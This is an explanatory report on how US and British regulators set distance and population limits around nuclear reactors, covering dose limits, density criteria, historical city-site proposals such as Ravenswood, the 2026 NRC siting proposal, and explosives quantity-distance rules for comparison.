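The AEC's staff called the dose limits "necessarily arbitrary". They wanted doses that would cause no early signs of injury and, they believed, only a small chance of leukemia or cancer later. The NRC later put the risk of a fatal cancer from 25 rem at about 2.5 percent. That may be a reasonable benchmark for an accident that few people will ever experience, but it would be a poor definition of safety for someone who lived at the site fence and had to accept it as the expected outcome.

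The AEC's thyroid limit of 300 rem was less well justified. Standards for workers at the time allowed the thyroid six times the dose allowed for the whole body. Applying that ratio to the rule's whole-body limit would have given a thyroid limit of 150 rem. The AEC's staff also knew that a release giving an adult's thyroid 300 rem would probably give a small child's two or three times as much, with some chance of cancer in later years. The US Food and Drug Administration now recommends protective iodine tablets for children when their expected thyroid dose reaches 5 rem.

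In the NRC's *Reactor Site Criteria Including Seismic and Earthquake Engineering Criteria* (1996), the commissioners considered it highly unlikely, but conceivable, that a real person would receive a dose of 25 rem. They therefore rejected the view that the calculated dose bears no relation to what someone might actually receive.

### One limit over the worst two hours

That 1996 rule replaced the separate whole-body and thyroid limits for new applications with a single limit of 25 rem total effective dose equivalent. This measure weights the dose to each organ by the harm it is likely to do and adds up the results.

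Part of the industry wanted a limit of 34 rem. The NRC's general radiation standards give the thyroid a weight of 0.03, so the old thyroid limit of 300 rem counts as 9 rem, and adding the old whole-body limit of 25 rem makes 34. The NRC instead added up the risks of fatal cancer. It estimated a risk of 2.5 percent from 25 rem to the whole body and 0.2 percent from 300 rem to the thyroid. The total, 2.7 percent, corresponds to 27 rem to the whole body. The commissioners rounded this down to 25 because they thought 27 would suggest more precision than the calculation had.

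Parillo objects that neither sum reflects how the old limits worked. A large reactor almost always reached the thyroid limit long before the whole-body one, so adding the two counts a dose that the plant would never have reached. He calculates that a plant at Zion that just met the new limit could give a person at the boundary about 450 rem to the thyroid, 50% more than the old rule allowed. The NRC acknowledged that the change relaxed the rule in practice.

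Parillo also found it hard to defend a public limit of 25 rem, five times the 5 rem that operators in the plant's control room may receive over a 30-day accident. He proposed 10 rem for both. He also listed the doses that American plants calculate for their own exclusion boundaries. Under the new measure, these range from 0.25 rem to 24.4 rem, so all are within the 25 rem limit, but the highest is only 0.6 rem below it.

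The 1996 rule also changed which two hours are used to calculate the dose. The old calculation assumed that the material escaped from the core all at once, so the dose was highest in the first two hours. Research had since shown that most of the material might not reach the building's air for an hour or more. An applicant must therefore test every two-hour period and use the one with the highest dose. The NRC's offices had disagreed about this, according to the record of a June 1996 NRC meeting.

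Critics called the moving window illogical because it seemed to imply that someone would walk up to the fence after the accident had begun. The commissioners replied that nobody should take this imaginary person too literally. The calculation was mainly a way to judge how well the plant and site would limit a release.

In 1996, the NRC moved the dose calculation from Part 100 to Part 50, which covers plant design, because experience had shown that the calculation affected leak rates and filters more than the choice of site. Plants that already had permits could keep the old limits and source term, and a later rule (NRC, 1999) allowed them to switch to a newer source term.

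A much larger revision has since kept the 25 rem limit. Part 53, a new set of rules that reactor developers may choose instead of the older ones, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. It still applies the limit to the worst two hours at the exclusion boundary and to the full passage of the cloud at the outer one. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents* uses the limit to test the plant's design, and *Siting Requirements* uses it to check the site.

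Part 53 loosens the population center distance. A developer can keep the factor of one and one-third or ask the NRC to accept a closer site by comparing the site's risks to society with its benefits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed extending a similar comparison to the older rules. That proposal was still pending in late October, when the agency finalized a different rule. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that this was the agency's first major change to reactor regulation under the same presidential order.

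### How the rule compares with real accidents

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, came closest to the one the rule assumes. The core suffered major damage and the containment held. According to the NRC, the highest whole-body dose to any member of the public was about 0.1 rem, or 1/250 of the rule's limit.

DiNunno and colleagues had expected a gap of this kind. They estimated that shifts in the wind could cut the dose by a factor of 2 to 50 if the leak lasted for days, and that ordinary weather could cut it by a factor of 5 to 1,000 compared with an inversion. The comparison also makes the rule look a little more cautious than it is, because the 0.1 rem is for a real person, while the limit is for a hypothetical person standing at the fence, directly downwind. Still, the accident is good evidence that the calculation is cautious when the containment building works.

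The rule does not cover accidents in which the containment building fails. DiNunno and colleagues warned that the consequences would then be "many orders of magnitude" greater.

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in April 1986 had no American-style containment building, and its burning core released material for about ten days. Soviet authorities evacuated everyone within 30 kilometers (about 19 miles). The accident is a poor test of the American calculation because an applicant could not have used a leak rate of 0.1 percent per day for such a plant. It better illustrates the kind of accident that the population center distance was meant to cover.

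Fukushima is harder to dismiss because its reactors were of American design and had containments. After the tsunami of March 2011 cut off their cooling, three cores melted and the containments leaked. The Japanese government evacuated people within 20 kilometers, or about 12 miles, and later evacuated some areas farther to the northwest.

Authorities evacuate an area before they know how large the release will be, and at doses much lower than the 25 rem used in Part 100. US guidance, for instance, recommends evacuation or sheltering when people could receive 1 to 5 rem over four days. These evacuation distances therefore don't show that Part 100 put its boundaries in the wrong place, but they do show that a serious release can disrupt life far beyond the 4.5-mile low population zone that sprays made possible for the 3,000-megawatt plant. The 21 miles that the formula gives without sprays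 would have covered both evacuation circles, but only by coincidence, since the formula assumes an intact building and a much higher dose.

Fukushima also exposed a gap in how Part 100 treats several reactors on one site. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant can calculate distances for each reactor separately if an accident in one would not start an accident in another. The applicant must assume that all the reactors release material together only if they are connected closely enough for an accident to spread. That test doesn't cover a flood that disables several independent reactors at once. If three equal reactors released material at the same time, the formula would give distances roughly double those for one reactor.

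## How are the people around a site counted?

The dose limits in Part 100 apply to a hypothetical person at a boundary, no matter how many people live beyond it. Suppose the cloud from an accident drifts over 2,000 people and gives each of them 5 rem. If risk is proportional to dose, the NRC's estimate for 25 rem implies that each person has a 0.5 percent risk of a fatal cancer, so about 10 of them would die. Over a city, the same cloud might reach 200,000 people, and about 1,000 would die. The dose at the boundary is the same in both cases, so the reactor would get the same result under the limits.

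The population center distance keeps reactors away from towns to some extent, but it is a multiple of the low population zone's radius, which comes from the dose calculation. NRC's *Siting Considerations Related to Population for Small Modular and Non-Light Water Reactors*, a staff discussion draft from 2017, anticipated small reactors whose low population zone might reach only a few hundred meters. If the zone reached 300 meters, the population center distance would be 400 meters, and the reactor could be built that close to the edge of a city.

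### 500 people per square mile

The NRC's density criterion closes that gap by counting people directly. It appears in the agency's site suitability guide, known as Regulatory Guide 4.7. The limit of 500 people per square mile at every radius out to 20 miles allows these totals:

| Radius (miles) | Area (square miles) | Most people allowed inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1,570 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 6,280 |
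| 5 | 78.5 | 39,300 |
| 10 | 314 | 157,000 |
| 20 | 1,257 | 628,000 |

Because the limit applies at every radius, empty land farther out cannot make up for crowding near the plant. A circle around the plant that includes a town of 25,000 people and no one else must have a radius of at least four miles to meet the limit.

The smallest circles can rule out sparsely populated areas. A village of 2,000 people within a mile of the plant fails the test even if nobody else lives within 100 miles. NRC staff raised this problem in *Options and Recommendation for Population-Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors* because some developers want to sell small reactors to remote communities. Other developers want to reuse the sites of retiring coal plants, many of which have sizable towns within 20 miles.

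The criterion leaves out everyone beyond the largest circle, even if a city of two million begins 21 miles away. It also ignores direction, so 600,000 people count the same whether they live all around the plant or all on one side of it, where a single wind could carry the release over most of them.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that the criterion alone would exclude about 8 percent of the continental United States, according to the NRC staff's 2017 draft. That figure probably understates how much the criterion restricts a utility, because many of its customers live in the excluded areas.

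### Visitors and future neighbors

A census counts people where they usually live, so it misses those who spend their days or summers near a plant. The NRC asks applicants to add people who work, vacation or live part-time in the area, but to leave out those only passing through. Each person added counts for the fraction of the year he or she spends there.

Suppose a beach draws 20,000 people for eight hours a day, 90 days a year. The crowd is there for 720 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 8.2 percent of the time, so the beach adds about 1,640 people to the count. That is a fair average over the year, but in an emergency on an August afternoon, planners would have to move all 20,000.

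The criterion applies to the population when the NRC first approves the site and for about five years afterward. A site with 450 people per square mile in a county growing by 3 percent a year would have about 520 after five years and would fail. A company can also seek an early site permit, which settles questions about a location before the company decides to build. The company must assume the plant will be approved only at the end of the permit's term, and count the larger population expected by that date.

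Applicants also project the population by decade for 40 years after the plant starts up. These later figures inform the choice of site and the emergency plan, but the guide doesn't apply its limit of 500 people per square mile to them. The NRC also doesn't consider population growth after approval enough reason by itself to restrict an operating plant.

### Why the number is in a guide

The regulation requires that reactors be "located away from very densely populated centers" and states a general preference for areas of low density. If a site is away from such centers but not in a low-density area, the NRC may still accept it after considering safety, environmental, economic or other factors. The density figure of 500 appears only in the guide, which is not binding, and an applicant may propose another way to satisfy the regulation.

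In 1979 an NRC task force recommended density criteria that would not depend on the plant's design, so that a site would still offer some protection if the design failed. In 1980 Congress told the agency to separate siting from design and to specify demographic criteria. But when the NRC rewrote Part 100 in 1996, it left the density figure in the guide instead of adding it to the regulation. Its staff had first published advice on density in that guide in 1975.

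The commissioners wanted population density weighed along with a site's other characteristics. They thought a site with significant safety, environmental and economic advantages should not be passed over solely because more people lived nearby. A fixed density limit in the regulation would have left less room for that judgment.

The same commissioners expected the next generation of reactors to pose a very low risk even closer to a dense city than the NRC's practice allowed. They still kept the preference for remote sites as an extra protection. The density criterion is therefore hard to defend or attack with accident calculations alone, because part of its purpose is to protect people if those calculations are wrong.

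An applicant whose site is somewhat above 500 must look especially hard at less crowded alternatives. The denser site can still be chosen if, for example, it has less earthquake risk or needs shorter power lines. The NRC advises against a site "well in excess" of 500 but does not define the phrase. Its staff have also said that they would likely bring the commissioners any proposal that departed significantly from the guide, so the limit matters more than its legal status suggests. The wording has softened a little since the 2014 edition, which said that a reactor "should" meet the limit. The current edition, from 2024, says "preferably".

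### Britain: weighing people by distance and direction

British regulators developed a method in the 1960s that accounts for both direction and distance. They give each resident a weight that falls with distance from the reactor, because a release thins out as it travels. They then add up the weights for the whole circle around the reactor and for each wedge-shaped sector of it, and every total must be within a limit.

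Britain has used two limits on the population around nuclear power stations. The stricter one, for "remote" sites, reflects the policy for the country's first stations. The looser "semi-urban" limit followed a 1968 decision to allow gas-cooled reactors with concrete pressure vessels closer to towns, which led to the stations at Hartlepool and Heysham. The government's 2011 planning policy made the semi-urban limit a condition for new stations, and the draft replacement published in February 2025 kept a restriction on population density.

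The simplified example below shows what the weights do. Its weights are invented, not the British regulator's, and roughly follow the American dose formula, in which the dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5. The limit is the score of an imaginary site with exactly 500 people in every square mile.

| Distance (miles) | Weight per person | People at 500 per square mile | Weighted score |
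|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1 | 6,283 | 6,283 |
| 2–5 | 0.15 | 32,987 | 4,948 |
| 5–10 | 0.05 | 117,810 | 5,890 |
| 10–20 | 0.02 | 471,239 | 9,425 |
| Total | | 628,319 | 26,546 |

In a plain count, the people within two miles make up 1 percent of the total, and those beyond ten miles make up 75 percent. With the weights, the shares are 24 and 36 percent. If the circle has twelve 30-degree sectors, each may have up to a twelfth of the total score, or 2,212. A large town can push its sector over that limit even if the rest of the circle is nearly empty.

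This method requires someone to choose the weights, which depend on an assumed release and assumed weather. It therefore needs some of the accident modeling that a plain density criterion avoids.

### The waste repository test

The population test in the US Department of Energy's guidelines for choosing a nuclear waste repository mainly covers the land next to the site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Population density and distribution* disqualifies a site if any of the repository's surface buildings would be in a highly populated area, or adjacent to a one-mile by one-mile square in which the latest census counted at least 1,000 people.

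Under the guidelines, a site that is near such a square but does not adjoin it has only a "potentially adverse" condition, which counts against the site but does not rule it out. Remoteness from highly populated areas counts in a site's favor. The guidelines also require that the expected average dose to people in any highly populated area be unlikely to exceed a small fraction of the allowed limit.

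The square-mile test is easy to apply, and it does not obscure a dense village by averaging its population over a large, mostly empty circle. But it would not disqualify a site five miles from a city of a million, because no part of the city adjoins the buildings. For such a site, the Department would have to rely on the dose test and on a separate requirement that it be able to develop an emergency program.

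### Scaling the circle to the reactor

The 20-mile circle reflects severe accidents at large water-cooled reactors. In May 2020, NRC staff offered the commissioners ways to change it for advanced reactors, which include small water-cooled designs and reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. *Population-Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (Doane, 2020), which the agency's executive director sent to the commissioners, compares these options with keeping the existing criterion.

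The simplest change was to scale the circle to the reactor's power. Oak Ridge had proposed a measure of the combined risk to everyone nearby:

societal risk = π × r² × D × population density

Here r is the radius of the circle, and D is the size of the possible release as a fraction of a large reactor's. A reactor generating about 50 megawatts of electricity has a D of about 0.05. Five percent of 1,257 square miles is 63 square miles. The staff added 25 percent for uncertainty, which gives a radius of five miles. They allowed the same 628,000 people inside this circle, or 8,000 per square mile, roughly the density of Los Angeles.

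The example's limit of 8,000 people per square mile is stricter than the formula's. Putting the smaller radius and the smaller release into the equation would allow 160,000, 20 times as many, because doing so would count the reduction in the release twice. Even the limit of 8,000 would hardly restrict the choice of site, and the separate rule about centers of more than 25,000 people would determine which sites qualify.

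The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, called the power-based method overly simplistic. If the NRC were to change anything, the group preferred a full assessment of societal risk, including the cost of moving people and cleaning up land. The NRC staff thought this would take too long.

They instead recommended a circle based on the calculated dose. The applicant works out how far away a person could receive 1 rem in the 30 days after a release, and doubles that distance. The limit of 500 people per square mile then applies at every radius out to the doubled distance, instead of out to 20 miles. Industry groups and reactor developers also preferred this method, because it allows a smaller circle for safer fuel and other design features as well as for lower power.

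A reactor's site boundary might be a quarter of a mile away, where the worst accident considered would give a person 8 rem in 30 days. If the dose again falls with the distance to the power 1.5, it drops to one-eighth at four times the distance, which is 1 rem at one mile. The density limit then applies out to twice that distance, or two miles. At most 6,280 people may live inside that circle, and people living in the next 18 miles are no longer counted.

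If the designer could cut the release to an eighth, the dose at the site boundary would be 1 rem and no density test would apply beyond it. The reactor could then be built in a town of up to about 25,000 people.

Two of the method's choices, including the doubling, look less scientific than the calculation around them. According to a footnote in a draft of the staff paper, *Population-Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (Doane, 2019), the staff simply doubled a distance that applicants would be calculating anyway. They had also considered using the doses at which US guidance recommends relocating people, which might have tracked the economic damage better.

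The circle also depends on which accidents are included. The draft counted sequences of events with an estimated frequency as low as five in ten million per year for each plant. An accident that the analyst judges rarer than that has no effect on the circle, so the method depends partly on estimates of probability, even though it looks consequence-based. For a new design, those estimates rely heavily on models.

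The commissioners approved the dose-based method by two votes to one, in a decision released in July 2022. Jeff Baran, who voted against it, objected that advanced reactors lack the decades of operating experience behind existing ones, JD Supra reported. The staff had raised a related concern in their 2019 draft, which listed among the method's disadvantages that siting would no longer be independent of plant design. The 1979 task force had wanted that independence as a protection. The 2020 paper dropped the point from its list of the method's disadvantages.

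The NRC added the method to Regulatory Guide 4.7 as an appendix in Revision 4, issued in February 2024. An August 2026 copy of the NRC's list of guides still showed Revision 4 as the latest version. Applicants must account for uncertainty and may not rely on a single barrier to contain the release. These conditions partly address Baran's objection, but the size of the circle still depends on the applicant's own analysis of a design that may never have operated.

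### One site, four answers

Suppose a developer wants to build the reactor from the last example in open country with 50 people per square mile. A village of 1,200 people fills one square mile just outside the western fence. A town of 60,000 lies between six and nine miles to the east, all within one 30-degree sector. The table also shows the results if the town is three miles closer. The British-style row uses the invented weights and limit from above.

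| Test | Town 6–9 miles away | Town 3–6 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| Density criterion out to 20 miles | Pass: never above about 350 per square mile | Over the limit: 591 per square mile at 6 miles |
| British-style weights, by sector | Fail: 3,221 in the eastern sector, limit 2,212 | Fail: 6,777 in the eastern sector |
| Repository test | Fail: 1,200 people in the adjacent square mile | Fail, for the same reason |
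| Dose-scaled circle, out to 2 miles | Pass: never above about 350 per square mile | Pass, because the town is outside the circle |

The village makes the site fail only the repository test. The density criterion counts the village but averages it with the empty land around it. The town makes the site fail the sector test, even at the greater distance, because everyone in it lives in the same direction from the plant. If those 60,000 people lived in a ring around the plant instead, most sectors would score only 471. Even if the whole village fell in one sector, that sector would score about 1,670, and the site would pass.

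When the town moves closer, the two American reactor tests give different results. At 591 people per square mile, the density is over the ordinary limit, though perhaps not "well in excess" of it, so the developer would have to compare the site carefully with less populated ones. Under the dose-scaled method, the town doesn't affect the result.

Whether the site passes depends on the calculated release. If the true release were eight times as large, the dose would reach 1 rem at four miles instead of one mile. The circle would then extend to eight miles and include all of the nearer town, and the site would fail.

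## How did reactor regulators weigh remoteness against cost?

Building a reactor far from its customers costs a utility more, mainly because of the power lines. In New York City, the Consolidated Edison Company put the cost of lines at $3 million per mile, because many of them had to run underground. In December 1962, nine months after the AEC approved its site criteria, the company applied to build a nuclear station inside the city.

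Con Edison's proposed site was Ravenswood, on the East River in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. The plant would have generated 1,000 megawatts, more than all the other nuclear plants in the country combined, according to History News Network's *New York's Nuclear Future That Might Have Been*. *Containing the Atom*, the NRC's official history of the period by J. Samuel Walker, gives Con Edison's reasons. The company expected so large a plant to compete with coal and oil from the start. An oil-fired plant was already being built at the site, and a second would have made the air worse. Strikes had interrupted coal deliveries, and the company had no room to store a large reserve.

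The AEC's sample calculation gave a reactor the size of Ravenswood an exclusion distance of one mile, a low population zone of 16.5 miles and a population center distance of 21.5 miles. Ravenswood's exclusion area was 675 by 550 feet. About three million people lived within five miles, or roughly 38,000 per square mile, and the daytime population was five million.

Con Edison relied on the containment building instead. It proposed a concrete dome seven feet thick with two steel linings, and pumps that would send anything that leaked between the linings back inside. The company said nothing would escape even if the whole core melted. Its chairman, Harland Forbes, said the plant could go in Times Square. "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not," he argued, regardless of whether an accident would affect 500 people or five million.

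Many people in Queens opposed the proposed reactor. Between 250 and 300 of them came to a meeting in February 1963, and a city councilman introduced a bill to ban industrial reactors from the city. David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that he "would not dream" of living in Queens beside such a plant. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman at the time, replied that he would live next door to a modern one. He also suggested to the city council that, under federal law, only the federal government could judge the site.

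Time's *Nuclear Energy: Atoms Downtown* pointed out that refusing the plant would slow the development of cheap nuclear power, which the AEC was supposed to promote. But the agency's regulatory staff modeled the design on a computer and found that it would exceed the dose limits even if every safety feature worked. They thought that a plant on such a crowded site had to be guaranteed to release almost no radioactive material, and they saw no way for the company to prove that it would meet that standard.

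### Was the Canadian power really cheaper?

Con Edison withdrew the application in January 1964. Forbes said the company could buy hydroelectric power from Canada on better terms. Press reports put the Canadian price at 5 to 6 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour at the edge of the company's service area, compared with 6.5 to 7 mills from Ravenswood. One of the AEC's safety advisers was skeptical, because the Canadian power would also have to cross the city on expensive lines.

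A rough calculation suggests that the company's explanation could still have been true. A 1,000-megawatt line running at 80 percent of capacity would carry about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If Con Edison paid 10 percent a year on the line's cost, each mile in the city would cost $300,000 a year, or 0.043 mills per kilowatt-hour. Twenty miles would raise the Canadian price to between 5.9 and 6.9 mills, still slightly below Ravenswood's.

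On the same assumptions, transmission from a reactor 20 miles away would have cost the company's customers about 0.9 mills per kilowatt-hour, or around 13 percent of what Ravenswood's power would have cost. The saving from building at Ravenswood was unusually large because few other utilities had to bury so many of their lines.

### The unwritten limit

A year later Boston Edison told the AEC it wanted to build a 600-megawatt reactor at its Edgar site in Weymouth, about nine miles from the center of Boston. The site had transmission lines, and the company foresaw no trouble with zoning or buying land. A quarter of a million people lived within five miles and a million within ten. Both figures work out to about 3,200 people per square mile, more than six times the density criterion the agency's staff later adopted.

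Harold Price, by then the AEC's director of regulation, wanted to settle the matter with a public policy. His staff drafted a statement that would have kept reactors out of large cities until the industry had more experience with the new safety equipment. They proposed this even though they assumed that a major accident in a city would probably do no more harm than one 20 or 30 miles outside it.

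The staff were more concerned about smaller accidents, which they thought were more likely. At a rural site, a small release would thin out before it reached many people. Authorities could also evacuate hundreds or thousands of people much more easily than millions. Walker treats this as the answer to Forbes, whose argument ignored the number of people to be evacuated.

The commissioners refused to adopt the statement. Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, thought the statement would delay large city reactors until at least the 1970s, and the staff estimated they needed about ten years of experience. Commissioner James Ramey thought four or five years might be enough. The AEC's reactor development division called a ban unrealistic and warned that it would damage the public image of reactor safety.

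Any public statement about city sites was awkward for the AEC because it wanted Congress to renew the Price-Anderson Act, which was due to expire in 1967. Under the act, the government indemnified the owners of nuclear plants. If the AEC said reactors were safe enough for cities, Congress could ask why their owners needed government protection, but banning city sites would suggest that nobody had yet shown reactors to be safe.

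The licensing staff privately enforced a policy against building large reactors in cities. In January 1966 Richard Doan, the head of reactor licensing, told Boston Edison that his staff would not approve the Edgar site until engineers had more operating experience with the safety equipment. He added that nobody at the agency wanted to say officially that large reactors in cities were unacceptable. By then the company had chosen a manufacturer and held public meetings about the plant. It eventually applied to build near Plymouth instead.

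Beck came closest to announcing the policy at a conference that March, when he said there was little chance of a large reactor in a city in the near future. A Con Edison official replied that his company would keep asking for city sites because of transmission costs.

The staff soon had an informal limit on how many people could live around a large reactor. Con Edison had proposed a second reactor at Indian Point with more than three times the capacity of the first. The safety advisers were increasingly worried that a severe accident could break the containment, and the design gained extra cooling systems and a tank to catch a melted core. The AEC approved it, but the staff agreed among themselves to oppose any large reactor at a site with more people around it than Indian Point.

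They applied that limit to Public Service Electric and Gas, a New Jersey utility that announced plans in December 1966 for a 993-megawatt reactor at Burlington, 17 miles from Philadelphia and 11 from Trenton. The safety advisers unanimously found the site unsuitable. To avoid a formal rejection, they told the company they did not see how they could endorse the plan, which left the company free to propose another site. It moved the project to Lower Alloways Creek, a thinly populated township farther down the Delaware River, where it planned the two reactors that became the Salem plant.

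The same company then proposed two more reactors on Newbold Island, in the river just south of Trenton. In 1973 the AEC's staff concluded that the company should build them beside Salem instead, mainly because far fewer people lived there. The company agreed and eventually finished one of the two, Hope Creek. The move probably cost less than most, since the company already owned the land and was building Salem there.

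The unwritten limit kept large reactors out of the middle of cities and caused the AEC little political trouble. Its main drawback was that a utility could work on a site for a year or more before learning that the site had no chance, which Price had hoped to prevent. The staff published no density figure until the 1975 siting guide.

### A task force and a computer model

The NRC's Siting Policy Task Force tried to turn this practice into rules. Its 1979 report, NUREG-0625, recommended a fixed minimum exclusion distance, a fixed emergency planning distance of ten miles, and limits on population density, all independent of the reactor's design.

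The density limits would have varied with each region's average population, as a concession to cost. A single national limit strict enough to matter in the West might have left utilities in the Northeast with few sites near their customers.

To write such criteria, the NRC needed to know how much harm an accident would do at different sites. In a study published in 1982, Sandia National Laboratories modeled the same hypothetical 1,120-megawatt reactor at each of 91 sites where American plants stood or were planned. A computer model simulated releases of radioactive material under many samples of recorded weather and estimated the deaths among people living around each site. The worst of the study's five source terms, or assumed releases, represented an accident in which the core melted, the safety systems failed and the containment broke open.

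The estimated number of early deaths depended heavily on the weather assumed. For the worst release at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, the average across all the weather samples was 92 early deaths. That November a congressional subcommittee published the peak figures, which combined the worst release with the worst weather. They were about 72,000 early deaths for Peach Bottom, 50,000 for one of the Indian Point reactors and 100,000 for Salem.

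The NRC objected that the peak results were extraordinarily unlikely. Critics thought that people living near the plants were entitled to know them. Both had a point, but the peak figures are a poor basis for choosing a site. Salem's peak figure was twice Indian Point's, although the AEC had moved two reactors to Salem's site because so few people lived nearby. A peak figure can come from a single unlucky case, such as rain that washes the radioactive cloud out over a distant city, so it doesn't measure the ordinary risk to people around a plant well.

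Later research also undermined the assumed release. In 2012 the NRC published detailed models of severe accidents at Peach Bottom and at Surry, a plant in Virginia. The modeled releases were smaller and slower than Sandia's worst case and caused essentially no early deaths. The 1982 study's comparison between sites is more reliable than its totals, because it assumed the same reactor at every site. But the comparison also depends on the size of the release, because early deaths occur only above a certain dose.

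### Why density stayed out of the rule

The NRC put off the new siting rule in the early 1980s while it studied source terms. In October 1992 it proposed a rule with much of what the task force had wanted, including a minimum exclusion distance of 0.4 miles and numerical limits on population density. The proposal drew critical comments, and the final rule of 1996 left out both the minimum distance and the density limits.

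The commissioners preferred to weigh population density against a site's other advantages. A footnote to the 1996 rule gives examples, such as better access to skilled labor and shorter transmission lines, which Con Edison had wanted at Ravenswood. But the rule allows this comparison only for sites "away from" very densely populated centers. A utility could therefore cite the cost of power lines to defend a moderately crowded site, but not one in the middle of New York.

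### The 2026 proposal

The rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would remove that restriction. Currently, a reactor must meet the population center distance and stand away from very densely populated centers. Under the proposal, an applicant could instead ask the agency to accept a site after comparing its "societal risks" with its "societal benefits". According to the notice, this could justify a reactor inside a center of more than about 25,000 residents.

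The risks mentioned in the notice are the extra radiation dose to the population and the economic damage from an accident. Its example of a benefit is reusing the equipment and connections of a retired fossil-fuel plant. The NRC would keep its general preference for thinly populated areas, and the dose limits for the exclusion area and the low population zone would still apply.

The proposal also divides power reactors into two tiers. A reactor is Tier 1 if a person at the exclusion boundary would receive less than 25 rem even if nothing reduced the release, and Tier 2 otherwise. Tier 1 applicants could do a simpler study of earthquakes, floods and other natural hazards, but applicants in both tiers could use the comparison of risks and benefits. The dose-scaled radius in the NRC's current guide helps only reactors with a small calculated release, whereas under the proposal a company could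 at least try to justify a large reactor near a city by its benefits.

The change is partly a response to demand for electricity. Gardner (2026), in *US nuclear power regulator proposes narrowing scope of environmental reviews*, reports that President Trump wants to put the country on a path to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, to meet demand from data centers, electric vehicles and cryptocurrencies. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The agency expects the whole package to save it and the industry $1.86 billion, but that figure also covers construction, fuel, license renewals and much else, so it does not show how much the siting change would save.

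Supporters had asked for something like this before July. The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* argues that limits designed for large water-cooled reactors delay advanced ones, add costs without a matching gain in safety and rule out usable sites, including existing nuclear plants. The argument is strongest for very small reactors and much weaker for a Tier 2 reactor of 3,000 megawatts. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a separate proposal, notes that research reactors and similar facilities, with thermal powers of up to tens of megawatts, already operate in densely populated areas.

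Public comments on the July proposal were due by August 31. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favors advanced reactors, asked the NRC to keep enough safeguards to protect health and the environment, according to a summary by Miranda McGuire. The proposal calls for roughly the kind of societal assessment the Union of Concerned Scientists had earlier preferred, but to justify sites that the present rule would exclude.

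The siting changes were still a proposal at the end of November 2026. The rule the NRC finalized in October does not amend Part 100.

### What is a mile worth?

The regulators did not say in any of these decisions how much money an extra mile of distance was worth. They set doses, distances and densities, and left the utilities to work out the cost. An NRC paper written after Three Mile Island said that safety policy should deal with "safety and economic tradeoffs", as the presidential commission on the accident had recommended, but the paper did not specify how much cost a given gain in safety would justify.

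Since 2022, NRC staff have valued each person-rem avoided at $5,200 when judging whether a safety measure is worth its cost. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, so 1,000 people who each receive 2 rem receive 2,000 person-rem in total. An applicant could use the same value to compare two sites, but the guidance for the July proposal does not yet exist and may require a different method.

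Suppose a utility can build at the edge of a city, or spend $60 million more on a power line and build in open country. A severe accident at the city site would cause an extra 10 million person-rem, or about 10,000 fatal cancers by the NRC's 1996 estimate, and an extra $100 billion in economic damage. If such an accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the extra harm averages

10,000,000 × $5,200 / 100,000 + $100 billion / 100,000 = $1.52 million per year

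The utility then adds up that harm over 60 years of operation. Federal agencies usually discount future costs, counting them for less the further off they are. The NRC's notice discounts its own savings at 3 and 7 percent. The table shows what the remote site would be worth at those rates and with no discount.

| Discount rate | Accident chance of 1 in 100,000 per year | Accident chance of 1 in 10,000 per year |
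|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | $21 million | $213 million |
| 3 percent | $42 million | $421 million |
| None | $91 million | $912 million |

With the lower accident chance and either of the NRC's discount rates, the remote site is worth less than the $60 million line, so the city site is the better choice. The remote site is better without a discount or with the higher accident chance. The estimate of how often a new reactor will have a severe accident could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so an applicant's choice of assumptions could decide the result.

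The method also gives no extra weight to accidents with many victims. Including that weight would raise the value of the remote site, and the NRC's staff would have to decide in the guidance whether to require applicants to include it.

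## How far must explosives be kept from homes?

Whether it pays to build a reactor far from a city depends on how often someone thinks it will have a serious accident. American distance tables for explosives need no such estimate. They assume that everything in the building will explode, and they set the distance to the nearest home by the weight inside. The military's quantity-distance rule is in the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025). Its basic formula is

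D = K × W^(1/3)

The formula is D = K × W^(1/3), where D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosives in pounds, and W^(1/3) is the cube root of that weight. K depends on the acceptable level of damage. For homes, K is 40 for weights up to 100,000 pounds and 50 above 250,000 pounds, with a separate formula for weights in between.

The required distance grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight because the blast spreads out in three dimensions. Eight times as much explosive releases eight times as much energy, but at twice the distance the blast fills eight times the volume. The energy in each cubic foot is then about the same as for the smaller charge at the original distance, and so is the peak pressure. Doubling the weight therefore adds only 26 percent to the distance, whereas doubling a reactor's power added 59 percent under the 1962 dose formula.

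The larger blast lasts longer, so it can kill at a lower pressure. The military estimates that 47 psi from 8,000 pounds of explosives would fatally rupture the lungs of 1 percent of the people exposed. With 125,000 pounds, 33 psi would be enough. The higher K for large quantities helps make up for this by lowering the pressure at the nearest home.

### What the rule accepts

The military uses lower values of K for roads and for other buildings on the same production line. The table shows the damage the military expects to an ordinary building at each distance from explosives that can all go off at once.

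| K | Peak overpressure | Expected damage to an ordinary building | Where the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 psi | Close to total destruction | Production buildings with a barricade between them |
| 18 | 3.5 psi | 50 percent or more of replacement cost | Production buildings without a barricade |
| 24 | 2.3 psi | 20 percent | Public roads, under 100,000 pounds |
| 30 | 1.7 psi | 10 percent | Public roads, over 250,000 pounds |
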